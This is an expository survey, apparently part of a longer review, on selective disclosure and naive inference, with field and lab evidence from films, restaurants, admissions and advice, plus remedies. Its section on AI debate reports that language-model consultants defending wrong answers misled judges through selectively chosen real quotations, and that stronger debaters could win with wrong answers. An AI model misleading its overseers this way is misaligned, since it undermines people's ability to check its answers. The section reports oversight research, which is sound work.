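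To isolate naive inference, a researcher needs to know the true quality of the sellers who did not disclose, how buyers treated them, and how buyers treated similar sellers who disclosed. Naive buyers would treat nondisclosing sellers better than those sellers' average quality warrants. A second audience that already knows the quality also helps, because nondisclosure should not change how that audience treats sellers.

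### Films without reviews

Films come close to meeting these conditions. Studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, but sometimes they don't, which the industry calls a cold opening. Critics review these films after release, so researchers can still find out how good they were.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that cold opening, or releasing a film without first showing it to critics, was associated with 10–30% more American box-office revenue among 1,303 widely released films. The comparison adjusts for critics' and fans' ratings, budget, advertising, number of theaters, genre and the fame of the stars. Their companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), starts from all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009, of which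 studios opened 163 cold.

The researchers then fitted two models to revenue and studios' decisions. In the equilibrium model, viewers assume that a cold-opened film has the lowest possible quality. In the cognitive hierarchy model, viewers who take no steps of reasoning assume that it has average quality. The table converts the results from logarithms to percentages. Quality is the film's percentile among all films in critics' ratings.

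| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films opened cold | 6% | 18% |
| Extra opening-weekend revenue | 6% | 35% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the equilibrium model | −10% | −7% |
| Extra revenue predicted by the cognitive hierarchy model | 11% | 19% |
| Actual average quality of cold-opened films | 13 | 24 |
| Average quality viewers expected, in the cognitive hierarchy model | 25 | 50 |

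Withholding films from critics was associated with a statistically significant gain in revenue only in 2006–2009. For 2000–2005, the model estimates that viewers took 1.6 steps of reasoning on average, which implies that about 19% of them read nothing into the missing reviews. For 2006–2009, the estimate is zero steps, which implies that all viewers were naive. The estimates for studios are 100 steps in the first period, the highest value the model allowed, and five in the second. Studios seem to have expected much more skepticism than viewers showed, and so withheld too few films at first.

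Two other findings suggest that viewers expected too much. Fans rated cold-opened films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which is consistent with disappointment. The extra revenue was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films usually open after the American reviews are out. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covers 856 films, reports a 15% gain in the United States and none in foreign markets or DVD sales.

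Naivete probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Even if every viewer was naive, the model predicts 19% more revenue in the later period, little more than half of the observed gain. Studios may also have withheld bad films that were easy to sell, for example because of a good trailer. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that heavier marketing went with lower revenue among cold-opened films. The film executives they interviewed didn't mention any such factor either. Still, they warn that the relationship may not be causal. The model also assumes that viewers expect the same quality from every cold-opened film, although thrillers and horror films were much more common among them.

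Some viewers may not have noticed that the reviews were missing. Revenue data can't distinguish them from viewers who noticed but drew no conclusion, since both groups expect an average film.

### Good sellers who stay silent

In some markets, the sellers that don't disclose are clearly the worse ones. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels in the United States, most low-fat salad dressings had a label and most fattier ones did not. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) mentions this case, along with the partial disclosure of cars' rollover risk and of toxic pollution. The paper's own study of restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, shows a more complicated pattern.

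Since October 2011, county inspectors arriving unannounced have asked the manager whether the restaurant wants a hygiene grade from A to D, which the county then posts online. The manager must answer before the inspection starts. Restaurants agreed to be graded in 58% of inspections. The county publishes the detailed findings either way, so the researchers could work out the missing grades. Restaurants agreed in 66% of the inspections that earned an A, 49% of those that earned a B and 30% of the rest.

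Among restaurants with an A, however, the cleaner half posted their grades less often than the other half (60% against 67% in their latest inspections). Those with better Yelp reviews and better past inspections were also less likely to post. This pattern did not appear among restaurants with lower grades.

Bederson and colleagues explain their results with countersignaling, a theory that Feltovich, Harbaugh and To proposed in 2002. Suppose strong and middling job candidates both have good grades and weak ones don't. Employers also read a confidential reference, which is always good for strong candidates, always bad for weak ones, and could be either for middling ones. Middling candidates mention their grades in case the reference is bad. Strong candidates don't need to, and silence plus a good reference sets them apart from middling candidates who got a good one by luck. In *False Modesty*,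 Harbaugh and To consider whether audiences treat boasting about good news as bad news in itself.

Practical obstacles probably explain much of the remaining nondisclosure. For example, the owner may be away when the inspector arrives, and the default is not to take part. Restaurants also can't be sure of their grade in advance.

An unposted grade in Maricopa County was only mildly bad news. About 49% of the inspections without a posted grade would have earned an A, compared with roughly 60% of all inspections and 70% of those with a posted grade. A naive diner who ignored the missing grade would therefore overestimate the chance of an A by about 11 percentage points. A diner who followed the unraveling argument and assumed a D would make a much larger mistake. The study doesn't measure what diners concluded.

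Business schools show the same pattern more strongly. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American schools in 2012 for any mention of a ranking. The table groups the schools by their overall rank in *U.S. News & World Report*.

| Rank | Share of schools that mentioned any ranking |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% |
| 11–25 | 40% |
| 26–50 | 88% |
| 51–75 | 76% |
| 76–116 | 67% |
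| Unranked | 66% |

Posting a ranking costs almost nothing, so cost can't explain why so many top schools don't post theirs. Applicants already know the best schools, so those schools may gain little from posting a ranking, or may withhold it as a countersignal. Schools that the *New York Times* mentioned more often were also less likely to post one. An applicant who always assumed the worst about schools that posted no ranking would place most of the top ten below schools ranked 70th.

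Schools also chose what to show. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the *Princeton Review*'s unordered list of good schools, while about 30% of unranked schools did. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72% obscured the details, for instance by writing "top 20" when they ranked 20th, or by citing an old ranking without the current one.

These figures describe the schools' behavior but don't show what applicants inferred. In *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos (2026) studied applicants' interest through records of where people sent their scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test. According to Poets&Quants (2026), the study found that a school can gain from being absent from a ranking, because prospective students don't necessarily treat the absence as bad news. But a school may be missing because it didn't qualify or didn't take part, so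 its absence is harder to interpret than a withheld grade.

### Optional test scores

In college admissions, the senders are mostly teenagers and the receivers are professionals who judge thousands of applications a year. Many American colleges stopped requiring scores on the SAT or ACT, the two main admission tests, when the pandemic closed test centers in 2020. Applicants could choose whether to send a score, and colleges generally said they would not penalize applicants who sent none.

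McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, studied 275,920 applicants to 50 selective colleges for entry in 2021. The researchers could see every applicant's SAT score, even when the colleges could not. Applicants with low scores withheld them more often. Applicants also compared their score with the rest of their application, and between two people with the same score, the one with weaker school grades was more likely to send it. The same person might send a score to one college and withhold it from a more selective one.

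Applicants withheld low scores more often in areas where the pandemic had canceled more tests. They seem to have understood that colleges could less easily assume a silent applicant there was hiding a score. Dye made the same argument about uninformed managers. McManus and colleagues believe theirs is the first field study to test it using differences in how easily senders can pass as uninformed.

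Withheld scores were lower than reported ones, but the gap varied by college. At the University of Texas at Austin, the 42% of applicants for 2024 who reported scores had a median SAT score of 1420, compared with 1160 for the others, according to university figures cited in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025). The gap was smaller at Dartmouth College, where 46% of applicants withheld their scores. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025), reported scores average 1465 in two test-optional years, and all scores average 1421 in two earlier years when Dartmouth required them. If the mix of scores stayed about the same, as the researchers assume, the withheld scores averaged about 1370. An admissions officer who inferred nothing from a missing score would assume the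 overall average of 1421, overestimating these applicants by about 50 points on a scale from 400 to 1600.

Sacerdote and colleagues could see some of the hidden scores because the college had already received scores for about 5,000 of the 26,000 applicants who withheld them. Admission officers did not use these scores. The table gives Dartmouth's estimated admission rates for less advantaged applicants, meaning those from poorer neighborhoods or disadvantaged schools, or whose parents had not been to college.

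| SAT score | Admitted if reported | Admitted if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1420 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 1420 or above | 10.2% | 2.9% |

Low scorers did slightly better by withholding their scores, and McManus and colleagues found a similar advantage at their 50 colleges. This could happen even if officers weren't naive, because a correct estimate of the silent group's average score is too high for its lowest scorers. Naive officers would overestimate the average, and admission rates alone don't show whether officers did.

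Conlin and Dickert-Conlin (2017), in *Inference by college admission departments*, studied two colleges that had made the SAT optional before the pandemic. They found that both colleges underestimated how strongly withholding a score was associated with having a low one. Cursed equilibrium predicts this mistake, and here experienced professionals made it. However, two colleges are a small sample, and an officer who gives applicants who withhold scores the benefit of the doubt may be following a policy rather than making a mistake.

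*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) explains why a college might want to make test scores optional. In its model, a college is worse off when the public dislikes its admission decisions, and it can reduce the disagreement by not seeing some scores. Colleges could therefore be treating applicants who don't submit scores generously on purpose. Because colleges promised not to penalize missing scores, it is hard to tell from pandemic-era data whether such generosity was deliberate or a mistake. According to The EDU Ledger, several of the most selective colleges, including MIT, Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth, have since resumed requiring scores.

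Officers can also estimate a missing score from the rest of the application, which changes who stays silent. In a 50-round laboratory game run by Chen and Jin, each participant had a public number and a private one, which tended to be high or low together, and could report or hide the private number. A computer playing the college admitted the half of the applicants it believed had the highest totals. When the computer treated silence harshly, 89.6% of participants with a private 3 reported it if their public number was 1, but only 21.4% if it was 5. Participants with high public numbers expected the computer to assume that their hidden number was high too. An officer who reads silence the same way for every applicant would therefore miss that a strong student may be hiding a middling score.

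### Where field and laboratory results differ

In one comparison, film viewers and laboratory receivers made errors of similar size. Without feedback, receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment overestimated hidden numbers by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of its length. The cognitive hierarchy model implies that film viewers in 2000–2005 overestimated hidden films by about 12 percentile points. In a cursed equilibrium model, the viewers' χ would be about 0.32, within the laboratory range of 0.28 to 0.40. But this is weak confirmation that the errors are similar, because the estimate for viewers is imprecise and assumes that naivete caused the extra revenue. The implied error was also about twice as large in 2006–2009.

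Laboratory and field results conflict on whether receivers learn from experience. Receivers in the laboratory corrected themselves when they saw the hidden number after every round, while film viewers seem to have become more trusting over the decade even though they saw the films. Viewers may not have connected their disappointment with the missing reviews, or the steady arrival of new young viewers may have offset any learning. Brown and colleagues favor the second explanation but say that they can't prove it. The studios had better feedback, since they saw the revenue of every film they withheld from critics, and they tripled the share of films they released this way.

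In the laboratory, the best senders nearly always disclosed, because receivers had no other information about them. Restaurants and business schools have reputations, and some of the best stay silent. Assuming that a silent sender is average is therefore a smaller mistake in the field than in the five-number game, and field data that record only who stays silent will exaggerate how many buyers are misled.

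Senders in the five-number game predicted receivers' guesses well, but applicants to Dartmouth didn't know how admissions officers would read their scores. Officers judged each score against the applicant's background, so an SAT score of 1400 was far more impressive from a struggling school than from a wealthy one. Yet students with that score were about equally likely to send it whatever their background, so many less advantaged students withheld scores that would have helped them.

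## Competing advocates as a remedy

A receiver who reads too little into silence can learn what a sender is hiding, without becoming more skeptical, if someone else knows it and gains by revealing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace this idea to Milgrom and Roberts, who showed that competition among senders reveals the whole truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the receiver to know it.

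### How a rival corrects a naive receiver

Suppose the five-number game has a second sender, a rival who also knows the number and can show it or stay silent, but earns more the lower the guess. The receiver is fully naive and guesses 3 when nobody shows anything. The original sender shows a 4 or a 5, and the rival shows a 1 or a 2. If the number is a 3, the guess is right whether or not anyone shows it. The receiver is therefore always right, whereas with one sender the naive guesses averaged 3.6.

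The result holds whatever the receiver guesses after silence, not only when the naive guess is 3. The original sender gains by showing any number higher than the guess, and the rival gains by showing any lower one, so only the number the receiver would have guessed anyway can stay hidden. This is true for every value of χ and every level of reasoning. The rival can also counter vague claims. If the sender says "between 2 and 5" when the number is 2, the rival can show the 2.

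For competition to help a naive receiver, the rival's interests must be opposed to the first sender's, not just different. If both senders want a high guess, both hide the 1 and the 2, and the receiver does no better than before. The receiver also does no better if the second sender wants a guess as close to 3 as possible. When the number is 1, the naive guess of 3 is what that sender wants, so neither sender corrects it. Milgrom and Roberts treat sufficiently opposed interests as an exception to their rule that competition doesn't protect unsophisticated decision makers.

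The rival must also have the evidence. Suppose the original sender always knows the number but the rival learns it only half the time. The sender hides the 1s and 2s, and the rival reveals half of them. When both are silent, the naive receiver still guesses 1.5 too high on average, but this happens in a fifth of rounds instead of two fifths, so the average error falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

If each advocate independently learns the number half the time, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 stay hidden equally often. The two sides' omissions then cancel, so the naive guess of 3 is correct on average. In this game, the receiver is misled less when both advocates are equally likely to be uninformed than when one is better informed than the other.

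The argument covers only facts that a rival can prove, not competing interpretations of the same facts.

### When disclosure is expensive

A rival can also make the first sender less open. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study receivers who interpret silence correctly and senders who each have their own evidence or none. If disclosure is free, each sender discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so the receiver gains only the rival's evidence.

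When disclosure is costly, adding a second source can make a sender disclose less. Suppose a sender wants the receiver to think a good state is likely. The sender's evidence implies a 60% chance of a good state, the receiver would put it at 50% after silence, and disclosure has a cost equivalent to 10 percentage points of the receiver's belief. Without another source, the sender is indifferent, since disclosure and silence are both worth 50. Now suppose a second source will reveal the truth half the time. When it does, the first sender's choice does not affect the receiver's belief, which the sender expects to average 60%. Silence is now worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, while disclosure is still worth 50, so the sender stays silent.

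Penalties for concealment reverse the effect. Suppose silence would leave the receiver's belief at 70% but reduce the sender's payoff by 10 points, perhaps because an auditor might find out. A lone sender is again indifferent, with a payoff of 60 either way. With the second source, the expected payoff from silence falls to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 55, so the sender discloses. Real penalties of this kind include the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

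Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, a sender who faces a rival may disclose less, and this loss can outweigh the evidence the rival adds, even if the two want opposite things. A receiver with several senders can also be worse off when disclosure costs fall or when one sender becomes more likely to have evidence, although either change would help a receiver with only one sender. Kartik and colleagues see this as a warning about lawsuits, where preparing evidence is expensive and people usually defend the adversarial system by saying it brings out information.

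### A jury that averages what it sees

Receivers may also have limited attention, and someone has to decide how to divide it. Cao and Sun add a second advocate to their model of a receiver who averages the evidence shown. In their example, there is one 9 for every four 4s, so the receiver should arrive at 5. If one advocate shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and each gets the same amount of space, the receiver arrives at 6.5 because the equal split hides how rare the 9s are.

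One solution is to assign each slot to a particular observation before anyone knows its value, and to leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds that observation. Suppose each advocate has 100 slots. The one who wants a high estimate has about twenty 9s to show, and the one who wants a low estimate has about eighty 4s. The average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5, so the receiver reaches the right answer without accounting for selection. If the advocates could reassign their empty slots to the observations they show, the average would be 6.5.

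Cao and Sun credit Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) with a similar result. In that model, a jury that treats the evidence from two litigants as a random sample still reaches the decision it would have made with full information when both sides produce evidence.

Opposed selection makes the receiver's estimate somewhat less precise even when it removes the bias. By Cao and Sun's formula, the variance of the receiver's error in this example is 36% higher than if the receiver had seen every observation. The correct average also depends on both advocates drawing from the same population. If one side's studies come from places where favorable results are more common, equal exposure to the two sides may no longer be right, and the best division of exposure can differ from one state of the world to another.

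### Paying people to look for evidence

The models so far mostly take the evidence as given and leave out the work of finding it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why it can be cheaper to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. An employer who can reward investigators only according to the final decision has trouble motivating a neutral one, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, and finding both leads to the same decision as finding neither.

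Suppose that searching for evidence on one side costs an investigator $100 and succeeds 30% of the time. A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the evidence changes the decision, which happens only if exactly one of the two searches succeeds. The investigator earns the bonus with probability 0.30 after one search and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 after two. The second search adds only 0.12, so the bonus must be at least $833 to make it worthwhile. An advocate for one side wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the opponent also searches, so a bonus of $476 is enough. The expected payment is $350 for the neutral investigator and $200 for the two advocates together, which just covers the cost of their searches.

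The neutral investigator's bonus also rewards concealment, because an investigator who found evidence for both sides could earn it by hiding the evidence for one. Advocates hide unfavorable evidence too, but each has an opponent looking for it.

Courts also let advocates question each other's witnesses, but more questioning does not always help. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a party who may have withheld part of the evidence and an opponent who tries to show this. The opponent chooses questions that make witnesses, including honest ones, look evasive as often as possible. As a result, the court makes as many mistakes as it would without the questioning, but more of them favor the cross-examiner. Both parties then have less reason to search for evidence, so decisions get worse.

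Letting the witness's own lawyer ask follow-up questions after cross-examination removes many of the false alarms. For a given body of evidence, the two rounds of questioning together produce fewer errors than no questioning, although the parties still search for less evidence than they otherwise would.

### Laboratory tests of competition

Most experiments on competition test a weaker form, in which sellers compete for customers and each can disclose only facts about its own product. A rival can't reveal what a silent seller is hiding, so the competition theorem doesn't apply. Competition can still work if customers avoid silent sellers.

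Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, had 173 participants in Nottingham play the five-number game for 30 rounds without feedback. Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two, each with a separate number. These receivers guessed both numbers and named the sender they preferred. The preferred sender had a 75% chance of being the one whose result counted for payment, and the sender who was not selected earned nothing.

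In an experiment from Zhang's doctoral dissertation, based on joint work with Penczynski, 160 students in Mannheim traded a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points. Each seller knew the product's value and could show buyers any of ten noisy measurements of it. The rules made it best for buyers to bid what they thought the product was worth. Buyers either faced one seller or chose one of four sellers with different products.

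| Experiment | Measure | One sender | Competing senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheth | Share of 2s that senders showed | 25% | 41% |
| Sheth | Share of 3s that senders showed | 71% | 85% |
| Sheth | Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Sheth | Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Zhang | Measurements shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Zhang | Average shown, minus true value | 75 | 46 |
| Zhang | Amount buyers took off the average shown | 67 | 14 |
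| Zhang | Amount buyers overbid | 6 | 25 |

Senders disclosed more in both experiments when they had competitors. In Sheth's, receivers almost always preferred a sender who showed a number to one who didn't, which gave senders a reason to show middling numbers. But receivers didn't lower their guesses after silence to match the worse numbers that remained hidden, so their error after silence grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Averaged over all rounds, they overestimated by about 0.2 with or without competition. They still earned more with competition, mainly because they faced silence less often. Seeing one sender's number next to the other's silence didn't make receivers more suspicious. Farina and Leccese found the same when one sender held two numbers.

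Zhang's buyers became less careful when they faced more sellers. With one seller, they lowered their bids by nearly as much as the selective disclosure warranted. With four, they lowered them by less than a third of the warranted amount, so they overbid by more even though the sellers had hidden less. Their average earnings barely changed, at 40 points per round with one seller and 43 with four.

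A follow-up tested some explanations by showing 93 new buyers evidence that sellers had chosen in the earlier sessions. In one version, the buyers' bids had no effect on any seller, which ruled out gratitude for generous disclosure. In another, buyers couldn't choose the seller, which ruled out an illusion of control. They hardly discounted the evidence in either version. In a third version, the four sellers on the screen had originally been monopolists, so their evidence was as selective as a monopolist's. Buyers again hardly discounted it and overbid by 56 points.

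Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, conclude that merely describing a market as competitive makes buyers more naive. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Sellers could exploit this naivety by making a market look more competitive than it is.

*Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) models competing firms that choose both their prices and what to disclose. In this model, neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated customers necessarily protects cursed ones, and campaigns to educate consumers can even encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive.

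*Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) reports an experiment closer to the competition theorem in one respect. Two equally informed senders with conflicting interests advised a decision maker, but having two senders did not produce more information than having one. Unlike in the theorem, the senders could lie, at a cost. When a rival can answer a true claim with a false one, the receiver has to decide whom to believe.

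### Debate between AI systems

People increasingly have to check the answers of AI systems that know more than they do, and AI researchers have borrowed the idea of opposing advocates to help. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that two systems argue for opposite answers, with a human or a weaker system as the judge. The proposal depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood.

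In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested competing advocates with questions about science-fiction stories. The advocates were large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and could read the whole story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the advocates' arguments. In debate, two copies of the same model defended opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. Both formats allowed 900 words in total, so the judge did not have more to read in debate.

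The advocates could make any argument, but a tool checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. This made the quotations verifiable disclosure and the commentary cheap talk. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could choose real passages that seemed to support it and leave out the rest.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
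|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

The table gives the share of correct answers, so people erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Since half of the consultants were defending the correct answer, the 22% probably understates how often a misleading consultant succeeded. If judges had believed every correct consultant, they would also have believed 44% of the wrong ones. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, did little better than chance as a judge of consultancies, which is about how it would have done by believing every consultant.

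The advocates were also models from 2023, and all of these systems are now far behind the best available, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern of results matters more. Khan and colleagues had the models write several versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

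Both debaters in this task had the same story, so the opponent had no independent source of evidence. But the opponent did have a reason to find passages the other side had left out, and could quote them to the judge and explain why they mattered. In a consultancy, the judge had to infer from the consultant's choice of quotations what else the story might contain, which is the step that naive receivers skip.

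The gap between debate and consultancy doesn't show how much of this benefit came from rivalry, because every debate included the case for the right answer and only half of the consultancies did. A single neutral model that quoted the best passages for both answers might have closed part of the gap. The effect of persuasiveness is better evidence that rivalry itself helped, because the same kind of skill had opposite effects in the two formats. The comparison is also harsh on single advisers, since an actual adviser who chose its own answer would probably be wrong less than half the time.

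The accuracy tests paired equally skilled debaters, but a more skilled debater can win with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Suppose that defending the right answer is worth 100 points. The right answer then wins 64% of the time between equal debaters, but a debater who is 200 points stronger would overcome that advantage and win with the wrong answer 64% of the time.

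Word limits can also favor the wrong side. Each debater had 150 words per round, and a misleading quotation can take one sentence to present and several to put back into context. Longer arguments might not solve this, because Khan and colleagues imposed the limits partly because language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. These judges were also influenced by which debater came first, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

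## Feedback, reminders and mandatory formats as remedies

Many receivers have no rival advocate to point out what a sender has omitted. Other remedies either help receivers draw the right inference or limit what senders can leave out, and which one works depends on the receiver's mistake. Suppose senders in the five-number game hide the 1 and the 2, and a receiver guesses 3 after silence. The receiver may not have thought about the missing number, may have misjudged which senders stay silent, or may know what senders hide but be unable to turn that knowledge into an estimate.

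Montero and Sheth's *Naivety about hidden information* gives a rough idea of how much receivers' errors come from misjudging senders rather than miscalculating. In Nottingham, 303 participants played the five-number game for 30 rounds without feedback. After every five rounds, receivers estimated how often senders showed each number, and could earn more for accurate answers. Montero and Sheth then used Bayes' rule to calculate the average hidden number those estimates implied. The true average was 1.92, the receivers' estimates implied 2.15, and their guesses averaged 2.22. About three quarters of the error therefore came from misjudging senders, who showed middling and high numbers more often than receivers thought. The rest arose when receivers turned their beliefs into guesses, and may reflect caution or generosity as well as miscalculation. Non-disclosure was obvious in this experiment,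 but real audiences often overlook it.

### Making the gap visible

Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, tested labels that point out missing information. They asked 1,104 online participants to imagine choosing a doctor. Doctors in the region had patient ratings for five qualities, and their trustworthiness ratings ran from 51 to 99. Some participants saw a profile of a Dr. Green with a trustworthiness rating of 52, 75 or 99. For the others, the profile left out that rating in one of four ways. Sah and Read used the answers to calculate the rating at which a doctor would do equally well by showing or hiding it.

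| What the profile showed | Rating below which hiding pays |
|---|---|
| No row for trustworthiness | 87 |
| A blank space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

The strongest label greatly reduced the benefit of hiding a poor rating but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put their likelihood of choosing Dr. Green at 49 if he refused to provide the rating and at 35 if he disclosed a rating of 52.

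The wording mattered even though "did not provide" and "refused to provide" describe the same choice. In another of their experiments, with 493 participants, people estimated a missing rating at 77 when the researchers had removed it at random, 76 when the doctor "did not provide" it and 70 when the doctor "refused". Part of the effect may come from the unfriendly tone of "refused", since participants also thought less of that doctor's competence and integrity. Doctors are unlikely to label their own profiles this way, so a website or regulator would have to do it.

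Dr. Green was fictional, so there was no correct answer for his patients to find. Sah and Read therefore asked 310 online participants to play doctors deciding what to show on a profile. On a scale from 30 to 90, 28% of those with a rating of 50 showed it, as did 54% of those with a 70 and 88% of those with an 80. If the three ratings were equally common, the hidden ones would average about 60, compared with 67 for all ratings. A label that led patients to assume the worst would therefore make them judge doctors much too harshly. Most participants seem not to have considered what patients would infer from a missing rating. Only 9% took this into account when explaining their decision about the trustworthiness rating, as did 7% of 56 health professionals in a similar experiment.

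An explicit label can make missing information more obvious. Sah and Read had 117 students move freely between four doctors' profiles. One doctor had a trustworthiness rating of 50 and a strong financial conflict of interest. Students rated their likelihood of choosing this doctor at 45 out of 100 when the profile showed both facts, 70 when it omitted them, 67 when it left blanks and 48 when it said the doctor "declined to disclose" them. Comparing profiles did not alert students to the gap without the label, much as a rival's disclosure did not make receivers more suspicious in Sheth's experiment. With the label, students treated the doctor almost as if they had seen the facts, though each group had only about 30 students.

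Warnings can also help when the information is available but easy to overlook. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference abstract, describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then added an alert for restaurants with low scores, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. The alert used the same threshold for a low score, so it gave little new information to anyone who had already read the score. Enke's reminder to think about unseen numbers also worked by directing attention.

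### Teaching receivers what senders hide

Someone who notices that information is missing still has to judge what its absence means. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, prompt feedback after each round nearly eliminated errors in this judgment, but buyers rarely learn the true quality of everything they buy. In a 2015 VoxEU article, Jin, Luca and Martin suggested an easier substitute: telling receivers what share of senders had shown and hidden each number. They reported that this improved guesses and increased disclosure. In the version published in 2021, however, guesses did not improve after receivers saw such figures, so the evidence is mixed.

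Receivers may find disclosure rates too hard to use. In the basic version of Montero and Sheth's game, senders showed 8% of 1s, 27% of 2s, 63% of 3s, 84% of 4s and 90% of 5s. To work out the average hidden number, a receiver has to subtract each rate from 100% and use the results as weights in an average of the numbers 1 to 5, which gives 2.03. Publishing that average would spare receivers the calculation, although it would soon be out of date if senders responded by disclosing more.

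Montero and Sheth hoped that talking to each other would help receivers. Each sender faced two receivers, and in one version of the experiment the two could chat for up to 60 seconds before guessing separately. In another version, the sender played a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the screen showed a card like those in British restaurant windows.

| | Basic version | Chat | Restaurant version |
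|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden number | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| Guess that senders expected | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

Neither change made receivers significantly more skeptical. With six sessions per version, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

Talking may not have helped because receivers rarely explained the sender's silence to each other. Of 2,302 chat messages, only 3% gave a plausible reason for it, while 27% were about what the receivers themselves would guess. Receivers who exchanged more messages about what senders do guessed lower, but people who were already skeptical may have written more of those messages. Montero and Sheth add that a receiver who had the right idea couldn't prove it, because nobody learned the hidden number. Consultation helped in earlier experiments on probability problems, where people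 can recognize the right answer once someone explains it.

In the restaurant version, senders expected receivers to be more skeptical but did not disclose significantly more. In a British survey from October 2019, 62% of respondents associated a missing hygiene rating with poor hygiene. Receivers in the experiment also understood that silence was bad news and mostly guessed below 3, but they underestimated how bad it was.

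Asking people to consider the sender's reasons has a similarly limited effect. In an experiment with 709 participants, Sah and Read asked half of them to explain why a doctor's rating was missing, and to estimate the lowest rating the doctor would show, before they judged the doctor. When the profile said that the doctor "did not provide" the rating, these questions lowered the likelihood of choosing the doctor from 42 to 36 out of 100. They did not lower it when the profile said "declined to provide", perhaps because that wording had already drawn attention to the doctor's choice. Overall, 86% of participants gave at least one explanation in which the doctor had withheld the rating on purpose, but only one participant concluded that the rating was probably the worst possible.

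### Disclosing the sender's motive

Receivers may also misjudge senders because they don't know what the senders want. Regulators often respond by requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission on the product they recommend. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with advisers who helped other participants estimate the value of a jar of coins. The advisers had better information and earned more if the estimates were high. They gave more biased advice when they had to disclose this conflict, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

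Suppose an adviser exaggerates by 10% when listeners don't know about the adviser's conflict of interest and make no correction. If disclosing the conflict leads the adviser to exaggerate by 16% and listeners to subtract only 4%, their estimates end up about 12% too high. Disclosure then leaves listeners worse off even though it makes them more skeptical.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues proposed and tested two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral license to be biased, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. However, according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, she found little or no effect on recipients, who did not discount the advice more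 or give significantly less accurate estimates. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to their clients.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can fail to protect clients even when it lowers their trust. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain), people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews such effects and argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of only revealing them.

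Experiments have produced mixed results on how far feedback, sanctions and professional norms prevent these problems. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many experiments with favorable results make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Reputation may protect clients better than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let clients choose among advisers with known track records. The advisers showed little bias, but introducing disclosure made their advice more self-serving.

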